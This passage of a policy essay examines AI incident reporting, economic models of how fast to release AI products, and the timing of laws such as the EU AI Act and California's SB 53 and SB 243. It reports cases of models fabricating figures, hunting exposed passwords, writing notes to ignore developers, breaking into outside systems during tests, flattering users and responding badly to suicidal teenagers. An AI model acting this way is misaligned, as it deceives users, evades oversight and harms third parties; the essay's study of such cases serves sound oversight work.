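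Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. This seems likely, and the law makes a narrow reading easy. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The Commission has drafted guidance on the definition, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the draft applies only to high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty, and not to general-purpose models.

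A lower threshold would prevent some of these disputes, but it would also bring in many trivial reports. The EU could instead require companies to log the incidents they decide not to report, with a one-sentence explanation for each. Inspectors could then check a random sample. This would add little work for companies, since they already have to classify each event, and the AI Office would learn how each company decides what to report.

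### What companies disclose voluntarily

On 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki report, OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment along with six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, or twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer.

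Cases involving third parties are often the ones where somebody outside the company needs to act. The Medicare breach would probably have gone onto this slower track. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before it finishes an investigation, but has not promised to.

A regulator could hardly have obtained the information in the six cases any other way. In one, a model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services, failed to find the earnings figures it was looking for, and made up figures instead. In another, an unreleased model wrote notes telling its future self to ignore developers' messages, and OpenAI counted 27 such notes. This evidence helps show that a kind of behaviour exists before anyone releases the model.

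By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune, most of them from May or June and so already several months old. The number does not show how common misbehaviour is. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that OpenAI can keep cases secret because the framework is voluntary. An employee who thinks the company should publish a case can appeal to senior leadership, but this is a weak safeguard if the leaders themselves don't want to publish it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks before outsiders revealed it.

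Other developers use their own criteria. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide what to report after such incidents, when and how. As with misuse reports, regulators can't compare totals until the companies count the same things.

Outside audits could help with this. On 29 September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start without a common standard to check companies against.

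An auditor can look for incidents a company has missed and question its decisions not to report others. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing, where regulators eventually had to set rules on independence and inspect auditors' work. Whether an auditor's findings reach government will depend on whether the auditor must report serious problems to anyone outside the company.

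### Routes that bypass the company

Outside researchers exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents because the agents had left traces on public websites. The researchers could not have found the notes that OpenAI's unreleased model wrote to itself. Journalists have the same limits unless someone inside a company talks to them, but journalists can publish within days and don't have to decide whether an incident meets a legal definition.

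Victims can report harm directly if they know that it happened and that AI was involved. California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. Such a reporting channel would not have helped Services Australia, which didn't know that anyone had broken in. Victims can more easily report fraud or a chatbot's harmful advice, because they have seen it.

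Courts can force a company to hand over records. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI after finding his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The lawsuit gave regulators far more detail about one case than OpenAI's estimates did two months later. But a lawsuit starts with one side's allegations, which can take years to test, and a settlement may keep the remaining evidence private.

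Employees know about problems that leave no trace outside the company. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. An employee can tell a regulator that managers decided to withhold something, which the company is unlikely to report. But one employee usually sees only part of an incident and may misjudge how serious it is.

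Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports mostly from news coverage, so they overrepresent the dramatic cases that the press prefers. Regulators can search them for earlier cases that resemble a new one, but can't use them to estimate how common a harm is.

These routes are most useful together. A regulator that receives a company's report, a victim's complaint and a researcher's findings about the same event can check each against the others. It can also use outside reports to estimate how many incidents the company misses. Suppose outsiders independently discover 20 incidents, 12 of which the company had already reported. This would suggest that the company reports about 60% of all incidents. The estimate is rough, because outsiders mainly find incidents that leave public traces and their 20 are probably not typical, but it is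 better than assuming that the company's reports are complete.

### What a regulator needs to use the evidence

The agency that received the Medicare email had a 24-hour security centre and penetration testers, who break into systems to find their weaknesses, so it had the skills to confirm the flaw. But it also needed someone who would recognise that an AI agent acting on its own was a matter for the whole government, and who knew whom to call. A single national contact point for AI developers, staffed at weekends, could have saved several days.

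Regulators also need enough analysts to review the reports. Suppose an office receives 500 reports a year and each takes two analysts three days. That is 3,000 working days, or about 14 full-time analysts at 220 days each. If a new law on near misses triples the number of reports, the office will need about 41 analysts, or a quick way to set aside the minor ones. Otherwise urgent reports will wait behind minor ones, and the broader law could slow the office's response to serious incidents.

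The analysts need different skills for different questions. A security engineer can confirm that an agent broke into a server, and a machine learning researcher can judge from the agent's records whether it misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. A statistician estimating how common such behaviour is would need to know how many of the billions of runs that OpenAI searched had internet access. The office also needs a clinician to assess a report about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager.

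The AI Office has stronger legal powers than the other recipients. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can use these powers to follow up an incomplete report if someone there notices what is missing.

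Martino Lena worries that officials will still not see the choices behind a company's safety claims, such as when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result. She proposes a public list of these choices, on which each company would state what it decided. The same approach would improve incident reports. A company could state how it searched for similar cases, how many records it examined and when it stopped. The Office could then judge whether "no further incidents" meant there were none or the company had hardly looked.

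It is less certain that the EU has the staff for such work. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, asks whether regulators have the resources to enforce the rules. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend when models escape a test and reach real systems, as a Google model did when it entered those of three companies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams could shorten delays in detection and reporting, because officials would no longer have to wait for a company to decide that something was worth reporting. But the teams would need people who understand frontier models well enough to notice a problem, and the companies being monitored compete to hire the same people.

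## Formal models of how fast to release

A regulator that receives good evidence still has to decide how many people may use a product while the evidence comes in. Economists have modeled this choice mathematically, with answers ranging from releasing at once to waiting for decades. They disagree mainly about whether people discover a harm by using the product or in some other way, and about how much adoption can be reversed.

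### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, divides the future into two periods. An imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses the adoption level *x* in the first period, from 0 to 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. The product is harmful with probability *μ*, in which case each unit also does damage *d*, larger than *b*. If the product is harmful, the planner discovers this during the first period with probability *x*, so adoption by 10% of people gives a 10% chance of finding out, and adoption by everyone shows for certain whether the product is harmful. The planner gives the second period a weight *δ*, less than 1.

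Suppose that the planner can withdraw the product completely. Releasing it to everyone at once is then worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which people receive only if the product turned out to be harmless. Full release therefore pays if

*μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

(Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from the payoff above.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9, a planner who can learn from use would accept a chance of harm of up to 32%, compared with 20% for one who could learn nothing. Releasing a product that at first does more harm than good on average can therefore be worthwhile, because the planner can stop the harm and keep using the knowledge.

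If nobody can withdraw the product, the first users are stuck with it even after the planner learns that it is harmful. A trial then helps only the people who have not yet adopted, and the value of what it reveals is

*δμ*(*d* − *b*) × *x*(1 − *x*).

Here *x* is the chance that the trial exposes a harmful product, and 1 − *x* is the share of people the planner can still protect. The value of learning from the trial is greatest when half the population takes part, because a tiny trial seldom exposes anything and a full release leaves nobody to protect. A planner who expects the product to do net good should release it more slowly than if they couldn't learn from the trial. One who expects net harm may still have a reason to release it to some people, unless the expected harm is too great.

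Gans's case for speed depends on evidence improving steadily as adoption grows. This was roughly true of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which users exposed within days. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as other harms that are hard to assess without real use. But they are also hard to assess when use is widespread, because once every court or college has a chatbot, researchers have no comparison group. The chance of recognising a harm may therefore be highest well before full adoption.

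Gans's advice to the public is more cautious than his model's most striking result. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, while people can still limit the damage.

### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of *λ* a year, and each sector already using the technology then has a chance *η* of being unable to switch back. Every quiet year lowers *μ*. A sector should switch when

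this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*,

where *L* is the lasting loss to a sector that is stuck.

If *η* is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. The case for delay in this model therefore depends entirely on irreversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

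In their numerical illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. If it happened, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times those sectors' output. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

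There are two reasons for a better technology to spread more slowly, odd as that seems. First, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Second, when output will be much larger in the future, a few years' delay does little harm compared with a permanent loss.

At the lower growth rate, their condition implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years. The model assumes that society learns about the technology's dangers during that time, even though nobody is using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early adoption may teach people something, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

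Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and compares it with learning from use. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best speed of release, relative to the best speed for a planner who cannot learn.

| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals the harm | Faster | Slower if the planner expects net good; faster or unchanged if the planner expects net harm |
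| Harm comes to light without use | No change | Slower if the planner expects net good; no change if the planner expects net harm |

Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography by testing unreleased models, but only wide use could show how many extra cases people would file in US courts. Gans points out that laboratory results carry over well when the product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and badly when the outcome depends on how people respond to it. The best speed of release may therefore differ for two harms from the same model.

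### Liability, testing and approval

In Gans's model, a planner decides how fast to release the product, but in practice the company usually decides, and other people bear much of the harm. Economists' standard remedy is to make the company pay for the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles at first concluded that combining mandatory testing with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap, even when companies could not pay for all the damage they caused. In their model, neither testing nor regulatory approval was enough on its own.

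They have since changed their recommendation because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a regulator thinks a product has a 25% chance of causing £1 billion of damage, and the developer sincerely puts the chance at 5%. The regulator expects £250 million of damage, but the developer expects a bill of only £50 million and may go ahead when it should not. The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance and adjust the charge for its optimism. But the regulator can't observe what the developer believes, so a developer could lower its charge by pretending to be more worried than it is.

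Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator decide whether a product needs a limited test and how many people may take part. After the test, the regulator either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The right number of testers depends on how much the information will be worth later, relative to the expected harm from adding another user now. Without regulation, a developer would run too large a test, or skip it and release the product to everyone, because it ignores most of the harm to other people.

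This policy achieves the best outcome in their model, but only because the company and the regulator see the same test results and the company can reverse a release. Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. They conclude that the regulator should then either allow the product or forbid it, and that a trial has no value. This conclusion is too strong, because Gans's formula shows that even an irreversible trial can protect the people who did not take part. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of the testing they have in mind, although Anthropic did not set it up as an experiment.

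Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, distinguish learning before release from learning after it. Their planner tracks the probability that a product is good. Before release, each test costs money and moves this probability up or down. After release, evidence keeps arriving, possibly at a different rate. The best policy sets three thresholds for the probability. The planner abandons a product in testing if the probability falls to the lowest threshold, withdraws a released product if it falls to the middle one, and releases a product only if it reaches the highest.

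Suppose these thresholds are 20%, 40% and 80%. A product with a 60% chance of being good should stay in testing if it is not yet on sale, but should stay on the market if it is. This is because the planner can resolve doubts before release without exposing the public, whereas withdrawal after release is final in this model. The planner therefore needs stronger evidence before withdrawing a product that may well be good.

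Henry and colleagues then ask which legal tools would lead a company to follow such a policy. If society gains little from a good product beyond the company's own profit, the regulator should control both release and withdrawal, and use liability to discourage the company from testing poor products for too long in the hope of approval. If society gains much more than the company does, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient about both release and withdrawal, because otherwise the company will do too little research.

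They point out that American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, whereas a new drug takes an average of twelve years to go from first laboratory tests to approval. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane. Because regulators could stop every flight, adoption was fully reversible in the sense these models use, but stopping the flights could not undo the deaths. High reversibility is a reason for faster release only if society can accept the harm that reveals the problem.

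Most releases can be only partly withdrawn. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study an example from competition law, where evidence about a merger's effects arrives only after the companies have merged, and separating them is possible but costly. The paper works out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. An AI company's business customers might want a similar promise before they reorganise their work around a model, but that promise would remove the main advantage of releasing in steps.

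### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the best size of a first release depends on reversibility. Suppose that a quarter of new AI products of some type are harmful. If everyone uses a harmless product, society gains 1 per period. If everyone uses a harmful one, society loses 4, after subtracting any benefits. The company first releases each product to a share *a* of the population. This trial detects a harmful product with probability

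*q* = 1 − e^(−3*a*),

so the first users reveal more than the last. After the trial, products that have shown no harm go to everyone. For products found to be harmful, the regulator can withdraw a share *r* of the adoption, and the remaining users are stuck. The second period lasts longer than the trial and counts three times as much. The expected value is

*V* = −0.25*a* + 3[0.75 − (1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *r*)*a*].

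The first term is the result of the trial, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. Inside the brackets, 0.75 is the gain from harmless products, 1 − *q* is the loss from harmful products that the trial missed, and the last term is the loss from harmful products that people can't give up. Releasing nothing is worth 0.

| Share of adoption that can be withdrawn | Best size of first release | Value | Value if everyone gets it at once |
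|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 0% | 34% | 0.43 | −1.00 |

If the regulator can withdraw everything, the company should release to everyone at once, as Gans found. If the regulator can withdraw nothing, the best first release reaches about a third of people, and full release is worse than never releasing the product. The rows of the table differ only in how much the regulator can withdraw. The products are equally dangerous in every row, and a trial of a given size is equally informative.

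Even the best irreversible trial, with 34% adoption, detects only about 64% of harmful products, and a product that passes still has an 11% chance of being harmful. A trial with less than about 10% adoption detects less than a quarter of harmful products. That is too few to justify continuing to release the products that pass, because the harmful ones would do more damage in the second period than all the harmless ones would do good.

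Some harms appear only at high adoption, as with an office that copes until nearly every applicant uses AI. Suppose the trial reveals nothing until adoption passes 70%, and *q* follows the same formula above that level. If nobody can withdraw the product, the best trial is just above 70% and has a value of −0.14, because most people already have the product by the time the harm appears. It is then better never to release it. If the regulator can withdraw everything, full release still has a value of 1.85. If the regulator could withdraw 8% of adoption, the trial's value would rise slightly above zero.

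Slower detection also lowers the value of a release. If *q* = 1 − e^(−*a*), the best irreversible trial has a value of −0.26, even when harm can show at any level of adoption. Full release of a completely reversible product is still worthwhile, but its value falls from 1.85 to 0.90. A regulator therefore needs estimates of both *q* and *r* for each harm. A company's record of withdrawing models is evidence about only part of *r*, because customers may not reverse their staffing decisions when a model is withdrawn.

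### What the example leaves out

The trial in the example always lasts one period. A longer trial might detect more harm, but people would wait longer for products that are harmless three times out of four. If the product is a tool that helps doctors find cancer, some patients would die because of the delay. The example can't be used to work out when a trial has gone on long enough, which is what Henry and colleagues' thresholds are for.

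The example also assumes that people use the same product in the second period that the company tested in the first. If a new model has replaced it and differs enough, the chance of harm may be close to 25% again, and releasing the new model to everyone based on the old trial would be a mistake.

Limiting a release to a third of people protects hardly anyone if a competitor offers a similar model to everyone. Competition can also make it harder for regulators to get reliable information from companies, as in a model by Callander and Li that Guerreiro and colleagues describe in an earlier revision of their paper. In that model, established companies share the regulator's interest in rejecting products that are worse than existing ones, but newcomers want approval whenever it is profitable for them.

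Finally, the example assumes that the regulator learns everything the trial reveals. Suppose instead that the company reports to the regulator only 60% of the harmful products it detects, and withdraws none on its own. With full release and complete reversibility, the value falls from 1.85 to 0.71, because the regulator can't withdraw harmful products it doesn't know about. If the company reports less than about 35%, full release is worse than never releasing.

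In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose adoption can only grow. People learn about it both from use and from the passage of time, and the company may know more than the regulator. Some side effects become visible only after enough people have used the technology for long enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator caps the scale of the technology and revises the cap as its own evidence comes in, and the company may expand more slowly than the cap allows.

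The cap works without the regulator seeing the company's private evidence because the model assumes that the company is more willing than society to take risks, either because it bears less of the harm or because it captures more of the gains. If such a company still stays below the cap, it has probably learned something discouraging, and society benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. They also show that a regulator would still want to follow this policy later, which is not true of the alternatives with the same guarantee.

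The proof doesn't give the cap for any real model. To set one, a regulator needs its own estimates of how likely harm is and how quickly evidence will arrive. It also needs a way to measure scale, which is difficult when a company uses a model internally or customers reach it through other companies' products. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and how to enforce them.

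## Whether the evidence comes before choices are hard to reverse

A regulator can revise a rule only as fast as evidence arrives and the law allows. OpenAI learned within three days that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering, but the EU took more than four years to go from proposing an AI law to imposing duties on the companies that build models like those behind ChatGPT.

| Interval | Example | Length |
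|---|---|---|
| Between releases | OpenAI's main public models, July to November 2026 | About 2 months |
| Growth of use | ChatGPT, from 100 million weekly users (November 2023) to 800 million (October 2025) | Doubled about every 8 months |
| First evidence of flattery | ChatGPT update of April 2025 | 3 days |
| First evidence of break-ins by models under test | Early Claude Opus 4.6, from incident to discovery | 7 months |
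| First evidence of harm to minors from companion chatbots | Character.AI, from public launch to first lawsuit over a death | 25 months |
| First evidence of slow harms | Studies of doctors, pupils and young workers | 9 to 46 months |
| First evidence of overloaded courts | ChatGPT's release to a study of court filings | Over 3 years |
| First official figures on AI fraud | From the first public face-swapping tools | About 8 years |
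| Reporting | Medicare breach, from OpenAI's internal record to its email | 29 days |
| Law-making | From proposal to duties in force | 11 to 51 months |

While a legislature spends a year on a law, a developer that releases a model every two months will release six. If use keeps doubling every eight months, it will grow to 2.8 times its earlier level over that year. Growth has to slow eventually, because a service with 800 million weekly users can't double many more times, but most of people's habits around using it will have formed by then.

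California has made law much faster than the EU.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53, frontier models | California SB 243, companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 21 April 2021 | 7 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 |
| Final approval | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 13 October 2025 |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Total | 51 months | 12 months | 11 months |

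The comparison makes California look slightly faster than it was. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that a state senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counted from the first bill, the process took 23 months. The EU also had to write a much broader law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules aimed at general-purpose models. One advantage of the slow process was that legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and they added such rules before the law passed.

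### Which harms leave enough time

Evidence about the flattering update came in time because OpenAI could undo the change in a day without needing a law. For most other harms, whether evidence comes in time depends on which remedy the regulator is considering.

Evidence about fraud comes very late, but some good remedies don't require anyone to give up AI. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, whatever tool the criminals used. A government could introduce such a rule at any time, even after late evidence, though the delay harms people who are defrauded in the meantime.

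People without lawyers had been using chatbots for more than three years before researchers measured the effect on court filings. A legislature could not easily stop them now, but it can still pay for more judges and clerks. Similarly, a hospital that learns late that its doctors' skills are fading can make them practise without AI, but the graduates of 2023 cannot enter that year's job market again.

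Evidence from use always comes too late to restrict an open-weight model or to prevent a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

### Companion chatbots and minors

Evidence from ordinary use did lead to a rule on companion chatbots. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. An early warning came in March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on a similar app. He was an adult, and his death did not lead to a rule for children in California.

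Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October, and her lawsuit made the case known around the world. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 the following January.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Death to lawsuit | 237 |
| Lawsuit to bill | 100 |
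| Bill to signature | 256 |
| Signature to law in force | 80 |
| Total | 673 |

The first delay was probably the longest one that a regulator could have shortened. For almost eight months, the company and the family had records that no authority was looking for.

SB 243 requires operators to tell people they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it was human. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

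Character.AI kept changing its product while legislators worked on the law. On the day of Garcia's lawsuit, it announced a warning that appears when users mention self-harm. It announced a separate model for teenagers that December and weekly reports for parents in March 2025. On 29 October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. The law took effect five weeks after that deadline, so its break reminders had little effect on the service that had prompted them. They still mattered on other services, where children could continue such conversations.

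The company's ban also went further than state law. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared it might amount to a complete ban. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from its main feature. The threat of lawsuits and further laws may have had more effect than SB 243 itself, though nobody can separate the two.

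The evidence behind the law let legislators answer few of the five questions a regulator might ask. It showed that some vulnerable children had formed intense attachments to chatbots and that the chatbots had sometimes responded terribly, but not how common this was or how many deaths the chatbots had caused. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury will decide those cases. California could reasonably act anyway because reminders and crisis referrals cost little, but the law doesn't require anyone to test whether a reminder every three hours helps.

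From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, which will provide some evidence. The first reports will come almost five years after Character.AI opened. When Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025, 72% had already tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

The law therefore came in time to change the products, which companies could still alter within weeks, but too late for Sewell and other children harmed before 2026. Some changes were still difficult. Character.AI cut teenagers' chat time gradually before the ban because suddenly losing a companion might distress them.

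Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that under-18s' accounts and data will not pass to the buyer. Before the auction, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. SB 243 applies to whoever operates the service, so a new owner would have to comply with it. But the right to sue is worth much less against a bankrupt company, and the best records of how children used the service could be lost unless a court or regulator preserves them.

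### The case for waiting

The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 as premature. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written in 2024, he argued that legislators would write a better law once catastrophic risks were clearer. To think that waiting was too dangerous, he said, someone had to believe three things:

- Models will leap from almost harmless to catastrophic.
- Nobody will control those models properly.
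- Governments will remain indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happens.

Ball found the first belief the most plausible and thought the combination very unlikely.

The US government's quick intervention over Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026 supports his point about indifference. But an alarmed government can still act badly. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) criticizes the country for having no neutral way to settle whether Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell. Waiting had left officials free to act, but they had no agreed procedure for doing so.

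Ball's confidence in developers' control has held up less well. He expected companies that keep their models on their own servers to notice misuse, though he admitted there were no good statistics on how quickly they did. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had records of break-ins by their own models for weeks or months before anyone there noticed the break-ins.

The argument also applies only to sudden dangers. Ball conceded that the US government has struggled with slow-moving crises such as the federal debt. That is a reason to start earlier on harms that build up gradually.

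Ball changed his position on legislation when the evidence changed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, he said that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, had convinced him that much stronger abilities were close. The model came out about a month after the last amendments to SB 1047. Ball supported SB 53, and pointed out that in the meantime there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. So the year's delay apparently did little harm, although nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

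Ball still opposed large steps, because "regulation invites path dependency". He thinks democratic governments should mostly react, with exceptions for well-defined threats. His main example was preparing new cryptography before quantum computers can break the old kind. The US standards agency published its first finished standards for this in August 2024. Those standards were ready when AI models exposed weaknesses in existing cryptography in 2026, so the preparation helped against a threat it wasn't designed for.

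### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited knowledge may justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the labels.

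Without such rules, they argue, the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before, or that companies choose to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the incident. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on its tenth mission, after the fleet had completed 24. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, those 24 missions could not rule out a failure rate of about 12%.

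Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registering models, outside risk assessments and regular reports on how people use a model after release. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU had adopted usage reporting, the measure that would give regulators the most evidence from ordinary use.

Casper and colleagues are closer to their opponents than the debate suggests. They criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, but Bommasani and his co-authors demanded strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues recommend measures to produce evidence sooner: protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a system for reporting harm after release. The two sides still disagree mostly about how much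 evidence should come before a burdensome restriction.

A harder objection is that requiring evidence may produce paperwork that nobody can check. SB 53 is the best test of this so far. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by having companies disclose how they manage risks and letting government bodies verify their claims. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

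The weakness appeared within weeks, when a campaign group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, less than 24 hours after the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball, who was advising an organisation that was writing a report on the law, took no side. He complained that the two sides could only argue online because no trusted body existed to settle the matter. He compared this to a country where companies must publish their accounts but nobody audits them.

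Ball proposed that private organisations, overseen by the federal government, check whether developers follow their own safety policies. He still opposed fixed technical standards because he doubted that officials could design good ones while the technology was changing so fast. He wrote that new models had once come every six to nine months and now came every three or four, and that automated research might soon bring noticeably better ones every month or two. This pace is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to require companies to let someone check their claims.

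In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball argued that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become compulsory licensing in practice. He had a stake in the question, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was one of the models affected. Eight days earlier, in June, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) had reported that he would lead a team there working on policy and internal governance. But he had a point about the order that created the programme, which expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes. The action against Fable 5 came ten days after the president signed the order.

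### Early rules become entrenched too

A rule can become as hard to change as a technology. Companies hire staff to comply with it, and those that can afford to comply may come to value the rule because it holds back smaller rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The request may be sincere and sensible, but legislators should expect large developers to defend rules that suit them. Mistakes in a law also spread when other legislatures copy it. SB 53 has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi.

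SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ball expects such thresholds to work less well over time. Casper and colleagues reply that if a threshold for a process rule covers a company it shouldn't, the only result is some extra paperwork. Their reply doesn't address the risk that a threshold will miss a dangerous model, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance.

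Trying to regulate early can also use up political support. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that rules against future dangers have immediate drawbacks, while their benefits appear only later, if ever. Warnings that don't come true make officials doubt the next warning, and the opponents of one bill are already organised for the next. He would have built government expertise first, for example through AI safety institutes, but admits that the case for doing so is less persuasive if dangers arrive suddenly.

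California's experience counts partly against Leicht. A year after the veto of SB 1047, the state had passed SB 53. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for the bill, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), although the bill grew considerably after that vote. The failure of SB 1047 apparently did not make legislation impossible, and the argument over it may have helped both sides find a version they could accept. But SB 53 was also weaker than SB 1047, as he would expect.

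One way legislators can make a rule easier to change is to give it an expiry date. This forces them to decide again, though they may just renew the rule. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers in 2001, it set expiry dates for 16 provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date is more useful if the law also requires someone to collect the evidence legislators will need by then.

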